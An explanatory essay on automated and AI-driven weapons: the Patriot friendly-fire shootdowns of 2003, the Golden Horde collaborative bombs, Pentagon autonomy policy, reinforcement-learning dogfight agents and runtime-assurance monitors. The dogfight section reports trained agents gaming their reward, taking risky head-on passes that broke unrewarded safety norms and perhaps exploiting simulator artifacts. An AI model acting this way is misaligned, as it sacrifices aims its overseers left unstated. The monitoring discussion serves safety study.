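On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays the account of U.S. Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the air defence command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the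 missile was real. The centre ordered a launch, and two interceptors destroyed one of the jets and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley gives a different account of the last step, in which the officer in charge at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only to prepare for a shot. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, is compatible with this account. It describes an order to bring the battery to "launch status" and says the proper procedures for doing so were violated.

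Hawley attributes the batteries' false missile track to electromagnetic interference, and Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, proposes a mechanism. A radar measures distance by timing how long its pulse takes to return. When two similar radars track the same aircraft, one can pick up an echo of the other's pulse and time it as if it were an echo of its own. An echo that arrives a tenth of a millisecond late adds 30 kilometres to the apparent round trip, and so 15 kilometres to the apparent distance.

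The resulting "ghost" lies in the same direction as the aircraft but farther out, and therefore higher. For example, an aircraft 20 kilometres away and 9 kilometres high would produce a ghost 35 kilometres away and nearly 16 kilometres high. At some aircraft heights and radar spacings, the ghost also has the speed and rate of descent of a short-range ballistic missile. Postol, a professor at MIT, was working from outside the inquiry, but *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, also links the F/A-18 shootdown to ghost tracks from Patriot radars operating close together.

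*"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) cites a television reporter, Robert Riggs, who found that false missile tracks had appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion. Crews had only unreliable mobile phones for checking these tracks with other batteries. The false track also explains how an interceptor could hit an aircraft that the crew may never have known was there. Hawley thinks the interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the supposed missile, found nothing, and homed in on the F/A-18.

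### Self-defence and the wider intent

Each battery's local objective was to protect itself and nearby ground troops from missiles. The coalition's commanders shared that objective but also wanted their own aircraft to return safely. The self-defence rule addressed only the first aim, so the safety of the aircraft depended on identification equipment and the crew's judgement.

Suppose a real anti-radiation missile always destroys the battery unless the crew fires, and a shot at a friendly aircraft always destroys the aircraft. Let p be the probability that the track is a missile. A crew that counted only its own losses would fire whenever p was above zero. A commander who valued the battery and the aircraft equally would want it to fire only when p was above one half. If p were between zero and one half, a crew pursuing its local objective would therefore fire when the commander intended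 it not to.

The shootdowns were only partly a specification gap, because the crews also lacked information. No Patriot crew would have fired on a track it knew to be an allied aircraft, whereas the drone that brought down the bridge would have done so even with perfect information. The objective mattered because it determined what the battery did without that information. For the Tornado, the criteria counted a missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile. The jammed drones in the worked example similarly treated a silent partner as absent.

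### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days of war, according to the Defense Science Board. The Board judged eight engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and called the missile defence as a whole a substantial success. Over the same period, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in airspace that some 60 Patriot fire units were monitoring. The Board puts the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1.

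With a ratio like that, even a very accurate classifier will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it flags every real missile and wrongly flags one friendly flight in 1,000. It will raise 9 correct alarms and 41 false ones, so each alarm has an 18% chance of being correct. If it wrongly flags a fraction f of friendly flights, that chance is 9 / (9 + 41,000f).

| Friendly flights wrongly flagged | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is a real missile |
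|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |

In a battle with as many missiles as friendly aircraft, the classifier that wrongly flags one friendly flight in 1,000 would be correct in about 99.9% of its missile alerts. Crews could then reasonably fire on an alert. With the same error rate, alerts would be far less reliable when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber missiles. The Board similarly says that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq.

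Patriot's rate of friendly fire depends on the denominator. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. Hawley counts eleven engagements in all, two of them against friendly aircraft. The Board estimates that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so a failure rate of one in a million could have been enough to cause a shootdown. The odds of a mistake were higher still when a crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, since all nine Iraqi missiles in the Board's count were ballistic.

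A second battery's alarm helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. If two batteries each wrongly flag one friendly flight in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will flag the same friendly flight about once in a million, and an alarm from both will be real more than 99% of the time. If a single cause misleads both, the second alarm adds no information, and the chance that the threat is real stays at 18%. Under Postol's mechanism, a neighbouring radar can create the track that its battery is then asked to confirm. The operators near Karbala may therefore have treated one error as two pieces of evidence.

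These calculations wrongly assume that every flight ran the same risk. An aircraft whose IFF had failed was in far more danger than average if it was descending towards a Patriot battery. Base rates can show that commanders should have expected some false alarms, but not which aircraft would trigger them.

### Crews and the automation

The RAF inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crews had practised recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. Crews trained this way learn to assume that an alarm means a missile, which was an unreliable assumption when many friendly aircraft were flying.

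Hawley traces this trust to the 1991 war, which left the Army overconfident about Patriot. The Army then used less experienced crews, gave them less training and taught them by rote drills. Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he has some interest in showing that the shootdowns were predictable. But the Defense Science Board, which had no such interest, also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

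He also doubts that anyone can do the job well. Automation turns an operator into a monitor, who has to stay alert through long stretches when nothing happens and then take over within seconds. An Army general described it to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People check less after long runs of correct results, and those who rarely control the system by hand are slower to notice when something is wrong. Officials said Patriot met the requirement for "positive human control", a forerunner of later U.S. policy on autonomous weapons, but in Hawley's experience this could mean little more than having someone at the console. He argues that such a system is in practice fully automatic when its crew is poorly trained.

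### Blaming the equipment and the training

Central Command's investigators blamed the Tornado's misidentification more narrowly on the aircraft's IFF and found that the battery crew had fired within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). On this view, the battery's objective was not at fault, and the remedy is better transponders and training.

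The RAF inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown. The Defense Science Board said that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

The explanation fits the F/A-18 less well. A ghost has no aircraft at its apparent position, and so no transponder there to reply. Better training might have prevented the confusion over the launchers, but *Machine Failing* doubts that even experienced operators could have done much to reduce the danger, because they had so little time and information to overrule the system. It puts more of the blame on how the Army and Raytheon, the main contractor, developed the software. They left most operator feedback until late in development, when changing the basic design was no longer practical. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation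 missiles, but the developers did not correct the fault and the Army did not warn crews about it in training.

Transponders will also keep failing. If the transponder had failed on one flight in 1,000 over Iraq, the safety of 41 flights would have depended on how Patriot treated a missing reply. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Investigators recorded several kinds of IFF failure, and the sailors on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Better equipment makes such failures rarer, but someone still has to decide what a battery should do when they happen.

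### Changes after the shootdowns

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft but weakened missile defence, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission. Hawley says the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. By luck, there were no more Iraqi missiles for it to shoot at. The Air Force still held that authority when he wrote in 2017.

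The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, sharing more data between air defence systems and giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft's IFF tested after take-off by an actual challenge and reply, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

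The U.S. Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added checks on decisions to fire, and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not make their training much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 continued in tests of new Patriot software, especially when testers gave crews unscripted situations they had not practised.

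## The Golden Horde bombs and US weapons policy

The Golden Horde bombs, which the U.S. Air Force tested between December 2020 and May 2021, followed fixed rules, as Patriot's computer did. Their task was harder because they had to divide targets among themselves after release. The Air Force Research Laboratory ran the programme and published a short account of each of its three flights. On the first flight, the bombs missed both of the targets they had chosen.

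### Seeker, radio and plays

The engineers started with the Small Diameter Bomb, a Boeing glide bomb that normally flies to coordinates loaded before release. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021) lists three additions. A seeker gathers information about the surroundings and can home in on GPS jammers, transmitters that interfere with satellite navigation signals. A radio links the bombs to one another, and a processor runs the algorithms that determine the group's actions.

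People limit those choices before take-off. A mission planner loads the rules of engagement, which for these bombs are a set of constraints used, among other things, to rank targets. The bombs may also use only plays from an approved list, which are established behaviours that the group can switch on or off when preset conditions hold. The Air Force Research Laboratory calls the method "play calling", after the quarterback in American football, who picks from moves the team has already rehearsed.

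At the river, one play might be a simultaneous strike on a gun position, which requires at least two bombs that are in radio contact and can reach it. If contact breaks, the group has to drop the play. Once the play sets the type of action, an assignment method like those in the worked example can determine which bomb takes which target.

### Three flights

On 15 December 2020 an F-16 released two of the bombs. They made radio contact, and their seekers detected a GPS jammer. The jammer was not the highest priority under the preloaded rules, so the bombs together picked the two highest-ranked targets instead. An improper software load kept the guidance commands from reaching the bombs' navigation system. Without the new target locations, the bombs flew to a failsafe point and hit neither target.

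The team corrected the software and checked it in simulations that included real hardware. On 19 February 2021 it released four bombs in a test described in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021). This time the bombs identified a target that appeared during the mission, assigned themselves to several targets under the preloaded rules, and synchronised their strikes.

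The last flight took place on 25 May 2021 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Two F-16s released six bombs, which formed a network with a ground station, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021). The ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target in flight. Two bombs made a synchronised attack on a single target, and two others made a synchronised attack on separate targets. The timing algorithm handled the new case without a software change.

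The target update matters most for commander's intent because it showed that a group of bombs can receive and act on the kind of message that never reached the drone at the old crossing.

Synchronised strikes are a more mixed benefit. Two bombs that land together cannot follow the wait-and-see rule from the worked example, so the second is wasted whenever the first would have been enough. Any gain must come from making defenders deal with several weapons at once. *Air Force Research Lab's Golden Horde Swarming Weapons* (Hitchens, 2021) quotes Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, who expects collaborating weapons to make up for those lost on the way to the target. Smaller salvos could then achieve the same effect as larger ones.

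The flights did not test that expectation. The Laboratory's accounts do not mention any bomb being shot down or cut off from the others, and the bombs established communications in all three flights. The accounts also omit how close the bombs landed to their targets and how many alternatives they had to choose from. All of this evidence comes from the developer, although the developer did publish its own failure.

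### Between the decision and the impact

In the first flight, the group's decision followed its rules, and the fault occurred between that decision and the bombs' movement. This doesn't quite match any of the four failures in the river mission. The closest is missing information, but the message was lost between two components of the same bomb, so a better radio would not have helped.

Both bombs hit a place that nobody wanted to hit, so someone who saw only the craters could easily have blamed the collaboration software. The engineers could separate the fault from the targeting decision because they knew which targets the software had selected as well as where the bombs fell. It would have been more dangerous if the planner had loaded a bad ranking and the software had worked. The bombs would then have struck the wrong targets accurately, and a test that counted only hits on the selected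 targets would have recorded a success.

The decision was also correct only by the planner's ranking. The flight showed that the bombs could apply a ranking, but not that the ranking was right. If a second wave of GPS-guided bombs had been due ten minutes later, a commander might have wanted the jammer destroyed first, just as the brigade needed the radar that the standing list had valued at six.

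The failsafe limited the damage the fault could do. A glide bomb has no engine, so it can't fly home or circle for long while its operators fix a problem. It will come down within minutes of release, and a failsafe point lets people choose the place beforehand. Choosing a safe place is easy on a test range, but in war a spot that was empty at the briefing may have a refugee column on it by the time the bomb lands.

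A designer could instead let a bomb continue to the last target it received. Let r be the probability that the intended target is still there, v the value of hitting it, and c the cost of hitting whatever has taken its place. If every bomb hits its aim point and a strike on the failsafe point is worth nothing, continuing is better when rv is greater than (1 − r)c, or when

r > c / (v + c)

If hitting the wrong target would do nine times as much harm as hitting the right one would do good, a strike is worthwhile only if the target is at least 90% likely to be there. A bunker might meet that threshold, but a truck usually would not.

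The failsafe worked in December because the fault left the navigation system with no new commands. It would not have caught wrong commands in the correct format. If the improper software load had changed the target ranking instead of blocking the output, the bombs would have received updated locations and would not have used the failsafe point.

### What became of the programme

The Laboratory had also planned to fly collaborative decoys, and then decoys and bombs together. By March 2021 it had cancelled both demonstrations, and the May flight completed the work on the bombs. The Air Force had said in January that it did not intend to put the technology on the Small Diameter Bomb. The bomb was a convenient carrier for equipment that might later go into other weapons.

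The money and effort went into the Colosseum, a simulation environment that pairs a real weapon with a virtual copy so that engineers can test new software faster. SIGNAL Magazine's *Networked Munitions Take Flight* traces the change to Will Roper, then the Air Force's acquisition chief, who had told the service to adopt digital methods. For the next phase, the Air Force Research Laboratory planned to combine simulation with tests on real hardware and on drones standing in for the weapons.

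Simulation suits the play method because engineers can run the same play under thousands of combinations of conditions, which nobody could afford with real bombs. But a simulation tests only the conditions that someone has built into it. It could have caught the December fault only if it included the connection between the collaboration processor and the navigation system and used the same software as the bombs.

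### Directive 3000.09

A prototype on a test range needs little policy, but a weapon for use in war has to meet the rules in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The January 2023 edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

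Under Department of Defense policy, testing, training and doctrine must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other relevant limits consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The policy's 2012 edition applied this rule only to time. Scharre (2023), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, points out that the area limit is new and that the older text required these measures to "ensure" the result, a stronger demand than sufficient confidence.

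The rule limits what a weapon may do but does not require it to serve the purpose of the operation. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A drone that brought down the bridge along with the gun would probably fall under this definition. The lone survivor that attacked target A and left the radar standing would not, because A was an approved target in the right place at the right time. The directive therefore uses the commander's intent mostly to limit harm, and it gives little protection against a group that uses up its munitions on permitted targets while the mission fails.

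The 2023 edition has no separate rule for lost or degraded communications. It lists "communications degradation" as a possible cause of failure, along with jamming, decoys and coding errors, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Otherwise the general rule applies. A weapon that has lost its link cannot receive further instructions from its operator, so if it can't finish within its limits, its only option is to end the engagement. For a glide bomb, that would mean something like Golden Horde's failsafe point. But if the weapon can still finish within its limits, it may continue, because the rule doesn't require it to be in contact with its operator when it fires.

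Groups receive even less attention. Developers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" during testing, which would cover drones that interfere with one another, but they do not have to compare the members' objectives with the group's objective.

### Which weapons the directive binds

The directive covers armed systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the services field it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

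| Weapon or system | Bound by the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon outside the exemptions below | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Yes | No |
| Operator-supervised weapon that defends bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles against incoming materiel | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | Yes | No |
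| Cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided or manually guided munitions | No | No |

Patriot in automatic mode seems to fit the exemption for operator-supervised defence, at least when it protects a base from missiles. Such weapons must still meet the directive's rules on design and testing. But the exemption depends on an operator being able to step in, and the crews of 2003 had neither the time nor the information to do that well. The last row matters for groups of agents because an unarmed scout drone may fall outside the directive even if it supplies the data armed drones use to choose what to attack.

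The Air Force Research Laboratory called the Golden Horde bombs "semi-autonomous" because they follow preloaded rules and run only approved plays. Under the directive, however, a semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks can be a specific group, but a type of target, such as one model of tank, cannot.

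A bomb could therefore follow every preloaded rule and still count as autonomous. If the planner had selected each object on the February target list, the bombs only divided up targets that a person had approved. If the pop-up target only matched a description, the bombs selected it themselves and acted as autonomous weapons under the 2023 definitions. It is unclear from the published account which happened. The May flight was clearer, since the new target came from a ground station. The label had no immediate consequence, because flight tests do not count as fielding and the older edition was then in force, but a production version would have had to be classified.

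Outsiders cannot easily check how the Pentagon answers such questions. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) has urged the department to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The 2023 edition of the directive may not be the final version. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. One of the White House's stated aims is that AI systems should "respect the chain of command".

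Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) described the update as still pending on 24 July. News coverage up to early October had not reported a new edition, so the Pentagon may have missed the deadline or made the change quietly. In April, it had revised its joint targeting doctrine without publicly disclosing the change. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them.

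Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the timetable. In a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that enemies might cause such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it fields, but he also wanted Congress to write human judgment over the use of force into law. The Senate's defence bill would do some of this and turn parts of the directive's testing rules into law.

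The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, though the debate has been confused on this point. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already pointed out that the earlier edition contained no such requirement, and the 2023 edition doesn't contain one either. It sets conditions for approving weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input. The department may follow a stricter practice, but a commander cannot rely on the directive to guarantee a human decision before each strike.

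### What a playbook leaves out

Plays make a group of weapons easier to approve because they limit where the weapons can end up. Suppose each of four bombs must finish at one of three approved targets or at the failsafe point. The flight can then end in 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 ways, but the bombs can land only at those four places. If the staff would accept up to four bombs landing at any of them, they can approve the mission without predicting which outcome will occur.

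Predicting the outcome is much harder. If the plays depend on ten yes-or-no conditions, one bomb can face 1,024 combinations. Four bombs that each take their own readings can face about a trillion, although many would never arise in practice. A short playbook can therefore keep a group within known bounds while its exact behaviour remains hard to predict. Pop-up targets weaken even those bounds, because the staff have approved a description of a target but do not know where the bombs will find one.

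Just Security gives the case of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the only approved play is an attack on a formation, the swarm should stop, and the tanks survive. If the commander wanted them destroyed before they could reach the crossing, the swarm has followed its instructions without achieving their purpose.

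A careful planner might have foreseen this and approved a second play, to search the area for single tanks. At 20 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel nearly 7 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the search would have to cover about 140 square kilometres to be sure of including them all. Any tank of the right type in that area might match the description, even if it was never part of the original formation. According to Just Security, such a search would arguably break the link to the human judgment behind the original target group. The second play would let the swarm adapt, but only by giving it part of the target selection that the directive's semi-autonomous category reserves for people.

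The play method limits how far a group can diverge from the commander's intent by limiting its initiative. This excludes harmful responses that nobody thought of in advance, but it also excludes useful ones. The scattered paratroopers in Sicily had no play for landing far from their drop zones, but they worked out what to attack because they knew what the operation was for.

That comparison somewhat overstates human judgment, since trained officers often misjudge their commander's intent. It also wrongly assumes that a bomb without a playbook would use its freedom as the paratroopers did. The bomb has only a ranking of targets and can't reason from the purpose behind it. When the ranking is wrong, more freedom mostly gives the bomb more ways to act on the error. Giving up initiative is therefore probably a smaller loss for weapons like these than for an infantry company.

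How much the prewritten plays limit the bombs depends heavily on the radio link. While the link works, officers can respond to unforeseen events themselves, as in May 2021, when the ground station sent the bombs a new target. Once the link fails, the bombs can use only the responses that planners wrote before take-off. Adding a play after every surprise helps, but the conditions for different plays then begin to overlap. If the scattered tanks meet the conditions both for a search and for a return to the failsafe point, someone must have decided beforehand which play takes precedence.

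## Air combat agents trained by reward

For the Golden Horde bombs, planners ranked the targets and engineers wrote the plays. In reinforcement learning, designers decide what earns reward, which is a numerical score, but nobody writes the behaviour in advance. A program called an agent observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward. At first its actions are close to random. Over many repetitions, a training procedure makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent also has to keep trying unfamiliar actions, because one of them may earn more reward than any it has found so far. The result of training is a policy, a mapping from situations to actions.

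The reward has the same role as the gun count in the river mission. A commander who sends up a fighter might want it to keep enemy aircraft away from the bridge, return undamaged and avoid hitting the village with stray shells. The designers have to express these aims as a quantity that a simulator can compute many times a second. Anything they leave out does not affect the reward, so the agent may sacrifice it for a tiny gain in something they included.

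### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in which eight teams' agents flew simulated F-16s in close-range dogfights. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other seven and then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0.

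*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), by the team behind Lockheed Martin's entry, gives the scoring rules. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone ahead of the aircraft's nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − d) / 2,500, which is 1 at 500 feet and 0.2 at 2,500. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it sank below 1,000 feet. The simulator's own reward counted only the damage an agent dealt.

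Heron's agent won its early rounds by turning straight towards its opponent, firing as it approached and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Human pilots in training normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. These rules are mainly meant to prevent accidents, but blowing up an enemy at very close range also endangers the pilot in a real fight.

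The scoring rule helps to explain the tactic. If two aircraft close at 1,200 miles an hour, each can aim at the other for about 1.4 seconds before they are 500 feet apart. With perfect aim, an agent inflicts 0.7 units of damage in that time. To inflict the same damage from 2,500 feet behind, it would have to manoeuvre onto the opponent's tail and then hold its aim for 3.5 seconds. The opponent has the same opportunity in a head-on pass, so the pass favours whichever aircraft aims better. An Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event called the agent's aim "superhuman" (Aviation Today, 2020). Inside 500 feet the agent inflicted no damage but incurred no penalty, so the rule gave it no reason to keep its distance once it had fired.

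It is less clear that a commander would object. The 500-foot rule protects pilots and aircraft that have to fly again the next day, and a commander with cheap uncrewed jets might welcome head-on attacks. The agent broke a norm that was not part of its reward. Whether it also departed from the commander's intent depends on how much the commander values the aircraft, which the simulator did not account for.

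The simulator also gave each agent information that no real aircraft has: the opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and remaining health, with no sensor noise. Daniel Javorsek, the Air Force colonel who ran the programme, told The Next Web (2020) that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed". He thought the agent might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" that its makers had not considered. The 5–0 result is therefore good evidence that a trained agent can outscore an expert under fixed rules, but weak evidence about combat, where a radar track may be late, wrong or caused by a decoy.

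### Lockheed Martin's selector and sub-policies

Lockheed Martin's agent came second overall and also beat a human pilot 5–0. It is a small system of sub-agents inside one aircraft. Three sub-policies can each fly the whole fight, and a selector chooses ten times a second which one has control. The selector resembles an orchestrator, but it hands over the entire aircraft instead of dividing up the task.

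An untrained agent almost never points at its opponent precisely enough to earn a reward for damage, so Pope and colleagues added smaller rewards for steps towards a good shot, a method called reward shaping. They used fighter pilots' advice to choose these rewards and gave each sub-policy its own mixture.

The control-zone policy tries to hold a position behind the opponent that the opponent cannot escape. One term in its reward is about +1 when the agent is directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, and about −1 when the two aircraft are nose to nose. The rewards for the other two sub-policies, an aggressive and a conservative shooter, have a term that depends only on how far the agent's nose points away from the target. This term gives the same reward for aiming at the opponent from behind as for aiming at it head-on, and the shooters learned to attack from every side, including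 head-on. The full agent also took head-on shots in the match against the human pilot.

The selector's reward is closer to the contest's score. At most distances within range, it earns 5 for each moment with the opponent in its sights and loses 5 for each moment in the opponent's. There is also a small penalty for pointing away from the opponent and a larger one for flying low:

altitude penalty = 4 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−(height − 1,300) / 20)))

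This is negligible at 1,500 feet, 2 at 1,300 feet and almost 4 at 1,200. The sub-policies have the same altitude penalty, but the conservative shooter earns only 3 for a shot. Suppose the aircraft is at 1,150 feet with its opponent in its sights and is not itself under attack. Leaving out the small terms, the two rewards point in opposite directions:

| | Shot | Altitude | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
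| Conservative shooter | +3 | −4 | −1 |
| Selector | +5 | −4 | +1 |

The shooter's reward favours climbing, while the selector's favours staying for the shot. Crashing ends the fight and any further reward, so the selector still has some incentive to avoid the ground. But a penalty for low flying does not rule it out, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

Each sub-policy had learned to stay high enough, but the selector might still have learned to combine them in ways that flew too low, so Pope and colleagues gave it its own altitude penalty. For example, the control-zone policy might dive after an opponent and be about to pull out when the selector switches to a shooter policy. The shooter policies trained on fights that began with one aircraft in the other's sights, so they may have had little practice at pulling out of such a steep dive. Testing each sub-policy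 separately would not reveal this problem.

The published results don't show that the penalty made much difference. The team tested 13 versions of the agent in 300 fights each. The 12 versions whose selectors had the penalty lost 27 of 3,600 fights by flying too low, or 0.75%. The one without it lost 3 of 300 that way, or 1%. The version that went to the final lost none that way. The comparison is rough because the versions differed in other ways and the agent's sub-policies kept their own altitude penalties throughout. But the results do show that agents trained with a penalty still sometimes lost by flying too low.

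Dividing the rewards also had benefits. The selector won at least as often as the best single sub-policy against every opponent, and significantly more often against many. It had trained on something close to the real score and could replace a sub-policy after a tenth of a second. An enemy also can't jam the connection between the selector and the sub-policies, because they are in the same aircraft.

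### The X-62A flights

The next step was to move such agents into a real jet. Pope and colleagues had already found that changing the computer an agent ran on could change the result of a fight. Given the same inputs, the same network produced outputs that differed by about a millionth on two types of graphics processor. At 50 actions a second, these differences accumulated and turned some wins into losses. The team solved this by cutting the agent's inputs to six decimal places and its outputs to two. Anyone who tests an agent on one machine and flies it on another has to check for the same fault.

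In early December 2022 developers loaded their agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and flew it several times over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). AlphaDogfight had prepared for this programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE). DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023, when the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot.

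The simulator agent had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe (The Washington Times, 2024), so an agent trained the same way would have been dangerous in that exercise. The test team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes. Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, a figure that Edwards Air Force Base also gives. This figure measures effort rather than safety, because it doesn't separate new safety rules from other changes.

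The agents followed all the training rules, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. The two safety pilots on board still had to be ready to switch the agent off. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* says they never had to take over, even in 1,200-mile-an-hour encounters less than half a mile from the other aircraft.

But 21 flights is a small sample. If every flight carried the same risk of a takeover, 21 flights without one would be consistent with a risk as high as 13% per flight, at the 95% confidence level. The software also changed between flights, so they did not all test the same version. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory disclosed who won the dogfights, so it is unclear how much performance the agents gave up to follow the rules.

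A safety pilot is a limited safeguard when two aircraft are closing at 1,200 miles an hour, because they cover half a mile in a second and a half. The X-62A therefore also has an automatic "safety trip" system. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with letting engineers update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance uses a separate, simpler monitor to override a controller that is about to leave a defined safe region. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this method the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term, because engineers cannot yet prove enough about how neural networks behave.

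The best-known example protects human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, uses no machine learning. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use it to explain how the parts fit together:

1. The monitor predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency recovery now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety margin.
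2. The safe region contains every combination of position, speed and attitude from which the recovery would still clear the ground. An aircraft can be outside it long before it hits anything, just as a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not crashed but can no longer stop.
3. When the predicted recovery path touches the margin, a backup controller takes over. On the F-16 it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.
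4. The system hands control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. Other designs wait for a person or a computer reset before they do so.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force had begun installing less than two years earlier, pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

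The system would have done the same with a neural network at the controls. It checks the aircraft's state regardless of how the pilot or program chose a command, so engineers don't have to verify it again each time they retrain an agent. That makes it well suited to a programme that changes its agents every few hours.

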